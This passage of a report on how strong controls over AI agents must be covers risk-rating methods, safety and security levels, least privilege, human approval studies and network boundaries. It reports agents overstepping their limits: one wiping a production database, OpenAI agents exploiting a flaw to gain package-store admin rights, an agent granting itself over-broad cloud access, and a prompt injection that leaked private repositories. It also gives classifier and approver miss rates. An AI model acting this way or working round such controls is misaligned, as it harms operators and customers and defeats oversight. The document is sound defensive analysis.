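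The team scores each event 0, 1, 3 or 5 on a set of criteria, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. For an electricity company, Freeman and colleagues give a weight of 3 to the area affected, the length of the outage and the breadth of the attack, 2 to safety and to confidence in the restored system, and 1 to cost. The highest possible total is 70. In their worked example, a power plant's turbine lost its lubricating oil after a power failure, which cost $42 million in repairs and lost income. The event scores 3(1) + 3(5) + 3(3) + 2(3) + 2(1) + 1(3) = 38, or 54 per cent of the maximum.

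Unlike the high water mark, a weighted sum lets low scores offset a high one. With these weights, an event that kills someone and does no other damage scores 10 out of 70, or 14 per cent. Organisations may change the weights, but raising the safety weight to 3, the usual maximum, only brings the score to 20 per cent. The sample criteria also suit power cuts better than stolen data, and they measure how long an outage lasts but not how quickly the harm happens. The method's third phase identifies what an adversary would need to learn to carry out the attack. This suits sabotage but not a case like PocketOS's, where the agent destroyed the database because it did not understand what it was deleting.

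The second phase is useful for any component. The team maps the systems behind each event and looks for "unverified trust", which is like following the arrows of an access graph backwards. If the backward search from "we lose the database and the backups" finds a component that the forward search missed, the graph is missing an arrow. Buddenbohm and Freeman, who wrote the laboratory's guide to this phase, warn that the finished map would give an attacker a roadmap. A company should therefore not keep its access graph in a code base that the release agent can read.

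The third method was written for AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, covers three things outside the model. The deployment context is the system's intended use and environment. Affordances are the resources and opportunities through which the system can affect the world, such as internet access, and permissions are what it may do with them. For instance, a system may be able to open a social media site without having permission to post. The report advises operators to consider every action an affordance could enable and its negative consequences, and to check for failures that spread to connected systems. Of the three methods, this advice comes closest to effective reach.

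Stix and colleagues' first step, however, still takes intended use into account. They compare two systems in a military environment, one that only transcribes archive documents and one that works in targeting, and count only the targeting system as high-stakes. That is fair if the archive system can reach only the archive, but misleading if it shares a network and credentials with the targeting system. They do want operators to check for cascading failures in both cases, and the result should be able to overrule the initial classification.

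The scale used by Stix and colleagues runs from Deviation (some harm, easy to contain) through Bounded Loss of Control (great harm, difficult but possible to contain) to Strict Loss of Control (permanent and maximal harm, such as human extinction). The line between Deviation and Bounded is about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted figure from a US assessment of national risks. They classify a real case in which a coding agent wiped a production database as a Deviation. Even if the online shop went bankrupt, its case would still be a Deviation. That threshold is reasonable for a government deciding which disasters to prepare for, but it doesn't help the shop judge its own controls.

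The scale also doesn't measure whether harm can be reversed. Its two axes are severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a row of dominoes partway, as opposed to standing the fallen ones back up. A deletion that finishes in nine seconds leaves little to interrupt, but the data may be permanently lost. Stix and colleagues also use one estimate of economic damage for both axes, so persistence can't vary separately from severity on their graph. They acknowledge that economic impact may not be the perfect proxy and that none of their boundaries is exact.

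### Does worst-case rating make everything "high"?

An operator could combine the best parts of these methods by listing every action within a component's reach, assuming misuse, and not letting low scores offset a high one. A serious objection is that almost every component would then be rated "high". Adding systems to the assessment can raise the highest score but never lower it, and in a well-connected company many access paths eventually lead to the same few administrator accounts. If a wiki assistant and the release agent get the same rating, the company can't use it to decide where to spend its money, and staff may stop taking it seriously.

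The published methods give partial answers. *RA-2 Security Categorization*, a copy of one control from NIST's catalogue, lets organisations divide the impact levels more finely. Freeman and colleagues suggest changing the criteria or weights if all the scores are too similar. This can help a team decide which event to deal with first, but it can't show whether a control is strong enough, because changing the weights doesn't change the harm.

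Reversibility is a better measure because it depends on facts about the system. Suppose the shop moves its backups to a separate cloud account, where the release agent has no way to delete them. The agent can still wipe the database and take the whole shop offline. The Idaho scales, loosely adapted to a shop, show the difference the move makes. If the backups are lost too, the event might score 5 for area, 5 for duration, 3 for breadth, 5 for confidence in the restored system, 0 for safety and 3 for cost, a total of 52 out of 70, or 74 per cent. If the shop is cleanly restored in under a day, area stays at 5, safety stays at 0 and the others fall to 1, a total of 24 out of 70, or 34 per cent. The scores are guesses, but the gap between them reflects a real change in what the company could recover.

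Separate backups cannot undo the theft of customer records, however, so any component that can read those records can cause irreversible harm. Components differ in how many records they can read. A support agent that can open only the record of the customer it is currently serving exposes far fewer people than a release agent that can read the whole table. Both deserve attention, but they may not need equally strong controls. How strong the controls should be for each rating is a separate decision.

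Some companies will find that nearly every component can still do large, irreversible harm. Then the rating is probably correct and the architecture is the problem. If even the wiki assistant can reach the backups, the company can trace the connections that allow this, and removing one may cost less than guarding the assistant as closely as the release agent.

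## How strong must the controls be for that harm?

The release agent could permanently destroy an online shop's orders and accounts, so its potential harm is high. But "high" is too vague to tell an engineer how strong a control must be. Safety engineers at chemical plants start from how often a disaster can be allowed to happen, while security engineers start from who might try to cause it. These methods produce different kinds of requirement, and the release agent needs both.

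### How often may it happen?

Suppose the pressure in a chemical vessel rises dangerously about once a year, and an automatic valve has to shut off the inflow each time. Safety engineers call each of these occasions a demand on the valve. If the plant's owner will tolerate a burst vessel only once in 100 years, the valve may fail on only one demand in 100. The general rule is:

required risk reduction = expected rate of dangerous events ÷ tolerable rate of disasters

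The highest acceptable probability of failure on demand is 1 divided by that factor. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts the results into four safety integrity levels (SILs). These are its figures for protection that faces no more than one demand a year:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
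| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose the shop expects to lose control of the release agent once a year and would accept losing both the database and the backups once in 1,000 years. Both numbers are invented. The formula gives a factor of 1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000, so the controls together may fail to prevent the disaster in only one of every 1,000 losses of control. That is the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, and an engineer who wanted any margin would choose SIL 3.

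This standard is demanding. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode missed 17 per cent of overeager actions, so it reduced them by a factor of about 6, which falls short of SIL 1. The comparison is rough because most of those actions would not have destroyed a company. The shop's other controls would have to reduce the risk by a further factor of about 170, and the two factors multiply only if the controls fail independently.

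Each harm needs its own tolerable rate. If the shop moves its backups out of the agent's reach, wiping the database costs it perhaps a day's trade. The shop might accept that once in ten years, and the factor would drop from 1,000 to 10 even though no control has improved. The theft of customer records needs a separate rate, which the shop shouldn't base only on its own losses, because its customers would suffer most of the harm. There is no official limit for stolen customer records comparable to those for deaths. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for instance, has long treated a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death as the most that a member of the public should have to tolerate from an industrial site.

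The expected rate of dangerous events is harder to defend. A refinery has decades of records on how often its pressure rises, while the shop may have run its agent for three months. If the true rate is once a month, the factor becomes 12,000, which is in the SIL 4 range. The table would also no longer strictly apply, because IEC 61508 uses dangerous failures per hour when demands are this frequent. Process companies rarely rely on a SIL 4 system and usually redesign the plant to need less protection. A shop that arrives at 12,000 should likewise take rights away from the agent.

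### Why an intelligent opponent breaks the formula

The probabilities in IEC 61508 describe random hardware failures, such as a valve sticking or a sensor drifting at a time unrelated to the pressure in the vessel. Software flaws and mistaken permissions are present all the time and cause harm whenever someone sends a request that triggers them. The standard classes these as systematic faults and addresses them mainly through rules for designing and testing systems, without calculating a failure rate. Most of what went wrong at OpenAI and Hugging Face was systematic.

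If a control wrongly allows one request in 1,000, a component that tries 1,000 different requests has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once, assuming each attempt is independent. Once it has found the gap, it can use it every time, so the control's probability of failure is close to 1 until somebody closes the gap. OpenAI's agents also posted their discoveries to a message board, and when agents share discoveries this way, one agent's success invalidates the estimate for all the others.

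*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, is about preventing theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that encode what it can do. RAND interviewed 32 experts and used their views to score the feasibility of 38 attack methods from 1 to 5. Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with ordinary security. RAND warns that more operations raise the chance of at least one success, and that feasibility might change substantially over time.

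Estimates based on records of past attacks would be too low because, according to RAND, most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Estimating an attack's price also works poorly. Developing a way to break into a web browser may cost $500,000, but a state that already has one pays much less to use it again.

The frequency method is still useful for malfunctions, because accidental errors, such as a component confusing two names, are not aimed at gaps in the controls. It also makes the operator write down how much risk of disaster it will accept, which it could avoid if it considered only opponents. But a low failure probability measured on accidents is no evidence that the control would stop someone trying to get past it.

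### Whom must the controls stop?

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 provides for a separate security analysis where deliberate attack is reasonably foreseeable, and it refers engineers to IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. IEC 62443 has four security levels, each of which describes an opponent:

- **Level 1:** casual or coincidental violations.
- **Level 2:** deliberate violations by someone with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation.
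- **Level 3:** sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to the system and moderate motivation.
- **Level 4:** the same means and skills as level 3, with extended resources and high motivation.

The owner divides a plant into zones and sets a target level for each one, which determines the concrete requirements. At level 2, for example, software has to prove its identity before it can use the system, and at level 3 each program needs its own identity. OpenAI's package-store credential, which many workloads shared, would have failed at level 3. An auditor can check these requirements without estimating any probabilities. However, an attacker of the kind level 3 is meant to stop can still break into a system that meets every level 3 requirement, because the requirements are only the committee's judgement of what should stop that attacker.

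These levels fit the different ways of losing control fairly well. A malfunction is a coincidental violation, so it belongs at level 1. A stranger who plants instructions in a bug report may belong at level 2, or higher if the shop attracts organised criminals. A component that knowingly exceeds its limits is harder to place because the levels were written with people in mind. The release agent has read the shop's code, so it has system-specific skills. It can make extra attempts with very little effort. Its "motivation" may depend on training, as with the research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. A capable model therefore probably belongs at level 3 or above, even if the shop has no human enemies.

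RAND's scale was made for AI companies. It has five levels, and each is the security needed to withstand operations of a given size:

| Level | Typical opponent | Effort on one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
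| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups on standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

RAND started by assigning each protective measure to the lowest security level (SL) at which an opponent could feasibly carry out the attack it guards against. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably feasible only for opponents at SL4 or SL5.

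Specifying people, time and budget is more precise than saying "moderate resources", and a company could in principle hire a team of that size to test its defences. But RAND's levels cover only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and the release agent could delete the shop's database without touching its own weights. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes extending SL4 and SL5 to integrity, which would include attempts to plant backdoors or secret loyalties in a model. That would address one cause of losing control, but it would not limit the access rights the component still has afterwards.

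### Work on the highest level

SL5 is not yet available as a finished design. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary version 0.1, published in March 2026 by members of a non-profit task force. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new security features in AI chips.

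The draft's network has no connection to outside networks and keeps the weights in smaller enclaves, where only approved, signed code may run. Thiergart and colleagues would also physically limit how much data can leave an enclave, so that the weights stay inside even if other defences fail. If a model's weights filled one terabyte and the link carried one megabit per second (both invented figures), copying them out would take about 93 days. A more skilled attacker can compress the data but can't make the link faster. The limit is easy to test, but it protects the weights only because they are so large. A 100-megabyte customer table would leave over the same link in under 15 minutes.

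Thiergart and colleagues leave several large questions open, including whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in data from outside. They count models that sabotage research or copy themselves out as insider threats, and argue that the defences against them overlap substantially with those against states. But this version includes no measures specific to misaligned AI, which is a serious omission for anyone who wants to use it against a component that is already inside. In an essay published by IFP, a US think tank, researchers behind the RAND levels have since proposed a national sprint towards SL5.

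### Why a more capable model needs stronger controls

Suppose the shop replaces the release agent's model with a better one and leaves every permission, firewall rule and approval step unchanged. The new model misreads fewer instructions, so the shop loses control of it once in ten years instead of once a year. But when it does, the new model gets past the controls one time in ten, compared with one time in 1,000 for the old one. (These numbers are also invented.) The expected rate of disasters is now 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, or once a century, which is ten times the rate the shop was prepared to accept.

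After the upgrade, the factor that the controls achieve drops from 1,000 to 10, but nobody at the shop would see this in the settings. The formula obscures it too, because the required factor falls from 1,000 to 100 as losses of control become rarer. Only the opponent method shows the change directly, because it counts the component as an opponent, and the component has just become stronger.

The possible harm can also grow, because a better model may find the software flaws that the access graph shows only as dashed arrows.

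Outside attackers become more capable as AI models improve. IFP's essay predicts that AI will increasingly empower adversaries with few resources. If so, someone with $10,000 may soon manage an operation that needed a much larger budget in 2024. RAND's description of the SL2 opponent would still be accurate, but the measures RAND chose to stop that opponent would be out of date. An operator that adopts any of these levels therefore has to review the measures as models improve, even if its own component hasn't changed.

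### What governments ask for

In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This advice limits the possible harm instead of specifying how strong the controls must be. The agencies took this approach because gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Until standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

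Limiting agents to low-risk work is sensible if nobody can show that a control fails only one time in 1,000, because a company can survive the failures. But the agencies don't say where low risk ends. They also recommend human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, which would hardly be necessary if agents did only low-risk work. The agencies acknowledge that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so they were probably writing partly for organisations that would ignore the main recommendation. Their guidance gives those organisations a long list of good practices but no way to judge when they have done enough.

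NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), written with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gives more specific advice to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It recommends building controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An operator who accepts this can't justify a weak control by arguing that the agent is unlikely to find the gap. (The document uses the term "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September told US federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains.)

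The practices are voluntary. They include testing the controls with both people and AI systems before use, but they set no pass mark. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise starting or resuming work only when the organisation's leadership is satisfied. Leaders therefore have to decide for themselves how much risk to tolerate.

NIST's definition of an "SI control incident" covers only uninstructed actions. Harm caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor counts as instructed, because an adversary directed it. This distinction is useful for investigating causes, but an operator that used the definition to count its losses of control would leave out every hijacking and set its required risk reduction too low.

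NIST has two broader projects under way. One adapts its existing catalogue of security controls to AI through overlays, which add, remove or adjust controls for a particular kind of system. NIST chose this approach because many organisations already use the catalogue and have procedures for assessing its controls, according to its *COSAiS Use Cases*. The planned use cases include single agents and groups of agents, but NIST is preparing one use case at a time. In January 2026 it issued an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants. At the end of May, the project's list of publications contained no overlay.

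The other project is a profile, a guide to applying NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026. In mid-November, NIST's project page, *Cyber AI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

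The overlays are more likely than the profile to set a testable standard of strength. An overlay can fill in blanks that many controls in the catalogue leave to the organisation, such as how soon it must disable an unused account. If NIST set that limit at ten minutes for a high-privilege agent's credentials, an auditor could check whether the operator met it. The SL5 draft, also an overlay on this catalogue, already sets a minimum certification level for network encryption devices. If NIST leaves the blanks empty, each operator will again choose its own values.

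### What AI developers ask of themselves

Several leading developers commit to stronger security once a model reaches capability thresholds they have set, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. They reason that strict security slows research and costs money, while a weak model in the wrong hands does little damage. Setting the thresholds in advance also makes it harder for a company to lower the standard under commercial pressure, although it can still rewrite its policy.

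The 2025 versions of three AI developers' safety policies differed in how precisely they stated the required strength. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matched its thresholds to RAND's security levels and recommended roughly SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security to stop opponents including criminal groups and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that targeted the company specifically. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards that would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At least in principle, an outside tester could test against the first two policies because they identify an opponent, but would have to decide what is sufficient under OpenAI's.

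However, the levels in Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's policies mainly concern weight theft. The shop rents its model, so it has no weights to protect. Capability thresholds also leave out the rights an operator gives its agent.

So the shop has to write its own requirement. For malfunctions, it can use the factor of 1,000 and revise the expected rate as it gathers records. For opponents, it needs an assumed-compromise test, in which testers start with the agent's access. Two experienced testers, using the strongest model the shop can obtain, might have ten working days and all of the agent's credentials to attack a copy of the shop's systems. The controls would fail if the testers deleted both the database and the backups, or copied out more than 100 customer records. The team size, time and limit are again invented, and another company could reasonably choose different ones. The shop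 should repeat the test before giving the agent a new model.

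## Does the component hold more rights than its task needs?

The shop's assumed-compromise test starts with every right the release agent holds, so the shop can make the test easier to pass by removing some of the agent's rights. Least privilege would leave the agent only the rights its current task needs, but few organisations manage this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a 2023 analysis in which cloud identities used 1 per cent of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, 99.8 per cent of which had more rights than they needed. Companies avoid trouble because most people never use their spare rights, but a component that looks for another way in after being refused access may well use them.

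### Least privilege step by step

The operator starts by giving the component its own identity. If the release agent deploys under an engineer's account, it holds all of that engineer's rights, and the logs don't show which of the two acted. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that each agent have its own keys or certificates. They also recommend keeping a registry of approved agents and having systems refuse any agent or key that isn't in it.

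The operator then lists what one task needs and grants only that. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. With an older type of token that covers all of the user's repositories, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two tools, both read-only. Researchers reported an attack in 2025 in which instructions planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, so no fixed set of rights suits both tasks.

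A grant can cover less than a whole tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also recommends limits on the arguments of a request (which object, recipient or amount), on how much data comes back to the model, and on what a sub-agent receives. The release agent's right to deploy could be limited to one version of the web shop and to certain servers.

Reading, writing and deleting need separate grants because they lead to different harms. Some systems make this difficult. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, changing a table's layout requires the owner's rights, which also allow deleting the table. The release agent's database credential has this problem. The shop could keep the owner's rights in a separate job that runs one approved layout change at a time, and let the agent only start that job. An agent that can write can also destroy data, for example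 by overwriting every customer's address, so a ban on deleting protects only data whose earlier versions the system keeps.

A component's rights should lapse when its task ends. GitHub, for example, can issue tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. Systems also have to check rights at every request, because if a system checks only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that withdrawing rights must interrupt tasks already under way. It also warns of sub-agents that keep running after someone shuts down their supervisor.

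An agent that has opened the customer table keeps those records in its context after its right to read them lapses. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose counting each right against the session until the operator discards the context. Following a rule from Meta, they would forbid any session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or contact outside systems, even if the agent never held all three rights at the same time.

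### When an agent acts for somebody else

The classic confused deputy was a compiler, a program that translates code. As *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the story, a user asked it to write its debugging output to the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an agent that has access to an HR database because it does administrative work there. An employee without that access asks the agent to show all employee salaries. If the database checks only the agent's identity, it returns the salaries.

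The remedy is to send the employee's identity along with the request and allow only what appears in all of these sets:

rights for this request = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ rights the task needs

An agent should be able to do only what both its own rights and its user's rights allow. If an employee may not read salaries, the database should reject a request for them from an agent working for that employee. The database, or a service in front of it, has to apply this rule. If the agent decides whose rights count, a cleverly worded request may cause it to decide wrongly. Checking the user's rights alone would not be enough, because an agent working for an administrator could then do everything the administrator can.

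Limiting an agent to its user's rights offers no protection when the user has full access and a stranger's text steers the agent. Suppose the head of HR asks the agent to summarise job applications, and one application contains instructions to look up salaries. Only limiting the agent to the rights its task needs can stop the lookup. Even then, if the task includes writing to applicants, the agent could put confidential information from their files into a letter. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that narrowing rights as one agent passes them to another can contain leaks to forbidden destinations. It also proves that a permission check that ignores the content and quantity of the data cannot stop a leak to a permitted destination that outsiders can see.

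### Written policy and effective permission

The shop's written policy describes the release agent as "deploys code". Its effective permission is everything that the company's systems would allow its identities to do. (Effective reach is wider, since it includes what the agent could gain in one system by way of another.)

Inherited roles are a common reason that a component holds more rights than its task needs. For example, an administrator puts an agent in a "deployment" group, and somebody later gives that group access to payroll. The agent gains the access too, although its own entry hasn't changed. An agent that runs under an employee's account inherits all of that account's rights at once.

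AI agents often seem to hold more rights than their tasks need, even at the companies that build the most capable models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. *A CEO Perspective on METR’s Frontier AI Risk Findings* (Meyers, 2026) reports METR's assessment that agents typically had similar permissions to whoever launched them. METR saw none of the four companies impose strict, universal limits, though one gave its agents separate credentials with tailored access. In a related METR survey of people who work with frontier agents, about 40 per cent said they let agents run any command for low-stakes work.

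Meyers, who heads a US law firm, does not say what percentage of agents had an employee's permissions. METR relied largely on what the companies disclosed, let them redact or anonymise details, and allowed any of them to leave the pilot silently. The companies may also have changed their practices since March. But a company choosing what to reveal is unlikely to make its access control look worse than it was, so the finding is probably not too harsh.

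A wildcard grant, such as "any action on any file", often covers far more than its author intended. Anthropic's August announcement about auto mode describes the rules that Claude Code users write to let certain commands run without a prompt. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written one by June 2026. Anthropic found that 5 per cent allowed any command outright, and another 43 per cent allowed a whole programming language such as Python. Allowing Python is nearly equivalent to allowing any command, because a Python program can run other commands.

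The right to grant rights is easy to overlook because it may be one line in a long list. An identity that can edit its own roles effectively has every right it could give itself. An agent can also grant more rights than needed by mistake. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The auto-mode classifier caught the attempt. Amazon's cloud lets operators set a permissions boundary, which limits the rights an identity can get from its roles. The boundary helps only if the component can't edit it.

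### Testing for excess rights

Testers can compute the component's effective permissions from the live settings. They list every identity the component can use, collect the rights each identity gets from any role, group or wildcard, and remove those blocked by an explicit denial or a limit on maximum permissions. They repeat this for each role the component could take on. If the component can grant rights, they also include every right it could grant.

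The operator can find rights to remove by comparing those granted with those used. Suppose the release agent has 60 rights and used 12 of them in the past 90 days. Another four are for emergencies, such as restoring an earlier version of the shop. The operator can probably remove the remaining 44. Amazon has offered a tool for finding unused access since 2023, so this comparison need not take long.

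However, the component may not have needed every right it used. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave agents a choice of tools when a less powerful one was sufficient. The agents often chose the more powerful tool, especially after a temporary failure. Parkinson and colleagues report that 6 of the 11 models chose it in more than 30 per cent of cases. Anyone who sets an agent's rights from its logs should therefore check whether a weaker right would have been enough.

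Testers also need to attempt forbidden actions, because they may have misread the settings. They can use the component's credentials on a copy of the systems to try to delete a backup, read the payroll, add a role and fetch data for a user who has no right to it. They should send each request directly instead of through the model, because a refusal by the model doesn't show that the target system would block the request. The target system should deny each request and log it. The testers can then withdraw a right during a task and measure how long the component can still use it.

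*Authorization Architectures* notes that the field has no agreed criteria for judging least privilege, and recommends measuring false denials and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. Controls that burden users too much can also weaken security. According to Anthropic, permission fatigue at Gusto, a payroll software company, was pushing engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely.

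### Human approval for irreversible acts

When a task needs a right that can cause irreversible harm, the usual safeguard is to have a person approve each use. An opinion piece from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, calls for human approval of actions including financial transactions, large data transfers, mass deletions and changes to access rights.

Anthropic has measured how well people use the power to approve or refuse commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Habit may explain the decline, but most testers approved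 the command even early in a session.

A check that stops 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands reduces the risk by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.864, or about 1.2, while the shop needs a factor of 1,000. An engineer guarding her own company's database would probably do better than these testers, who worked in a test environment and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. But the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and the gap between it and the testers is too wide to dismiss. Anthropic still advises human review for high-stakes changes, but a hurried review may add little, since the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

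Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual prompts. Many of those rejections may be about quality rather than danger, but a plan at least lets users see the combined effect of the separate steps.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better information helps. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent then asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. An ordinary prompt doesn't reveal the problem, because the recipient is permitted and the file name is unremarkable.

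Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests. This fell to 32.5 per cent when they saw the exact action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps. It fell to 24.2 per cent when the screen also stated what those steps would together cause. The median decision took 33 seconds with that statement and 16 with the ordinary prompt. The study was exploratory, and the further drop from adding the statement could be chance. In normal work far fewer than half of all requests are dangerous, so reviewers would probably be less alert.

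Reducing the number of approval prompts does not necessarily help people block overreach. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved every action separately. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never". The second group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18.0, but the share of overreaching actions it blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

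If a component never needs an irreversible action, blocking that action is therefore safer than requiring approval for it. The release agent has no reason to delete backups, so the shop should remove that right instead of adding an approval prompt. Approval makes more sense for an action that is only occasionally necessary, such as deleting an old table. The approver should see the table's name, the number of rows and the date of the last tested backup. The shop can also test its approvers, as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing them a dangerous request that the system will not carry out.

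### Can software choose the rights?

Choosing rights by hand for every task is slow. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to read a task description and predict which of 15 permissions the task needs. The data were 600 invented tasks at an invented company, with 100 kept for testing. Compared with giving an agent all 15 permissions, limiting each department to its usual rights reduced the risk-weighted total by 27.9 per cent, and adding the model raised the reduction to 84.4 per cent.

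However, the combined system denied a necessary right in 23 per cent of the test tasks. Noyan had set a limit of 10 per cent in advance, and no version met the full standard. The 84.4 per cent also includes necessary rights that the system wrongly removed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 per cent. An attacker who can influence the task description may be able to make the model grant too many rights.

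Other researchers try to make the agent choose less powerful tools. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, told eight models how much privilege each tool carried. This cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, but most models only tried the standard tools for longer before escalating. With an added instruction to use the least privilege, the best configuration completed 51.1 per cent of the scenarios safely, up from 18.8 per cent. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained agents for restraint and reduced uses of excess authority by 6.99 percentage points across 400 tasks. They conclude that such training does not replace permission gates. All these methods rely on the model to limit its own tool use, so they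 help with overeager mistakes but much less against an attacker who has hijacked the model.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose that an agent see a price for each extra right and pay it from a limited budget, while a separate service enforces the limits. The price rises as a session approaches a forbidden combination of properties. If the session already has a share φ of the combination, the price is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − φ). For a combination of three properties, the multiplier is 1.5 when the session has one and 3 when it has two, and the service refuses the third at any price. Nobody has yet tested whether agents would economise.

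### Signs of weak, adequate and strong practice

A wiki assistant that cannot do irreversible harm may need only adequate practice. The release agent needs strong practice for every right that leads to the backups or customer records.

| | Weak | Adequate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and rights | The agent runs under an employee's account | The agent has its own identity, with fixed rights for its role | The agent gets rights for each task, and they lapse when the task ends |
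| Effective permission | The company knows only its written policy | Staff compute effective permissions before launch and regularly remove unused rights | Staff recompute them after every change, and the agent cannot grant rights |
| Acting for others | Systems check only the agent's identity | Sensitive systems also check the user's rights | Sensitive systems check the user, the agent and the task |
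| Forbidden actions | Nobody has attempted them | Testers attempt them before launch, and the target systems refuse | Testers repeat them after each change of model or rights, and time the withdrawal of a right |
| Irreversible acts | The agent needs no approval, or asks so often that people stop reading | A person approves a short list of acts and sees the consequences | The agent lacks every such right it can do without, and the company measures how many planted requests its approvers catch |

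## What can the component reach over the network?

Even if the shop takes away the release agent's right to delete backups, a flaw in the backup system may let the agent delete them anyway. The agent can look for such a flaw if it can send requests to the system. OpenAI's agents had no administrator rights over the package store until they found a flaw that gave them some, and they could look for one because the network let them contact the store. Segmentation is meant to stop such requests from arriving.

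### From the process to the internet

A component's code runs inside several boundaries, one within another.

| Boundary | What enforces it | What the two sides still share |
|---|---|---|
| Process (one running program) | The kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices | The kernel, and often the same files and network access |
| Container | The same kernel, which gives the program a restricted view | The kernel |
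| Virtual machine | A hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several | The physical processor, memory and disks |
| Host (the physical computer) | Firewalls and switches outside the computer | The cluster's network, and the software that assigns work to machines |
| Cluster | Network rules and the cluster's own accounts | The cloud account, with its roles and services |
| Cloud account | The cloud provider's identity system | Links between accounts, and administrators with rights in several |
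| Edge of the internet | Gateways and proxies | Every service that talks to both sides |

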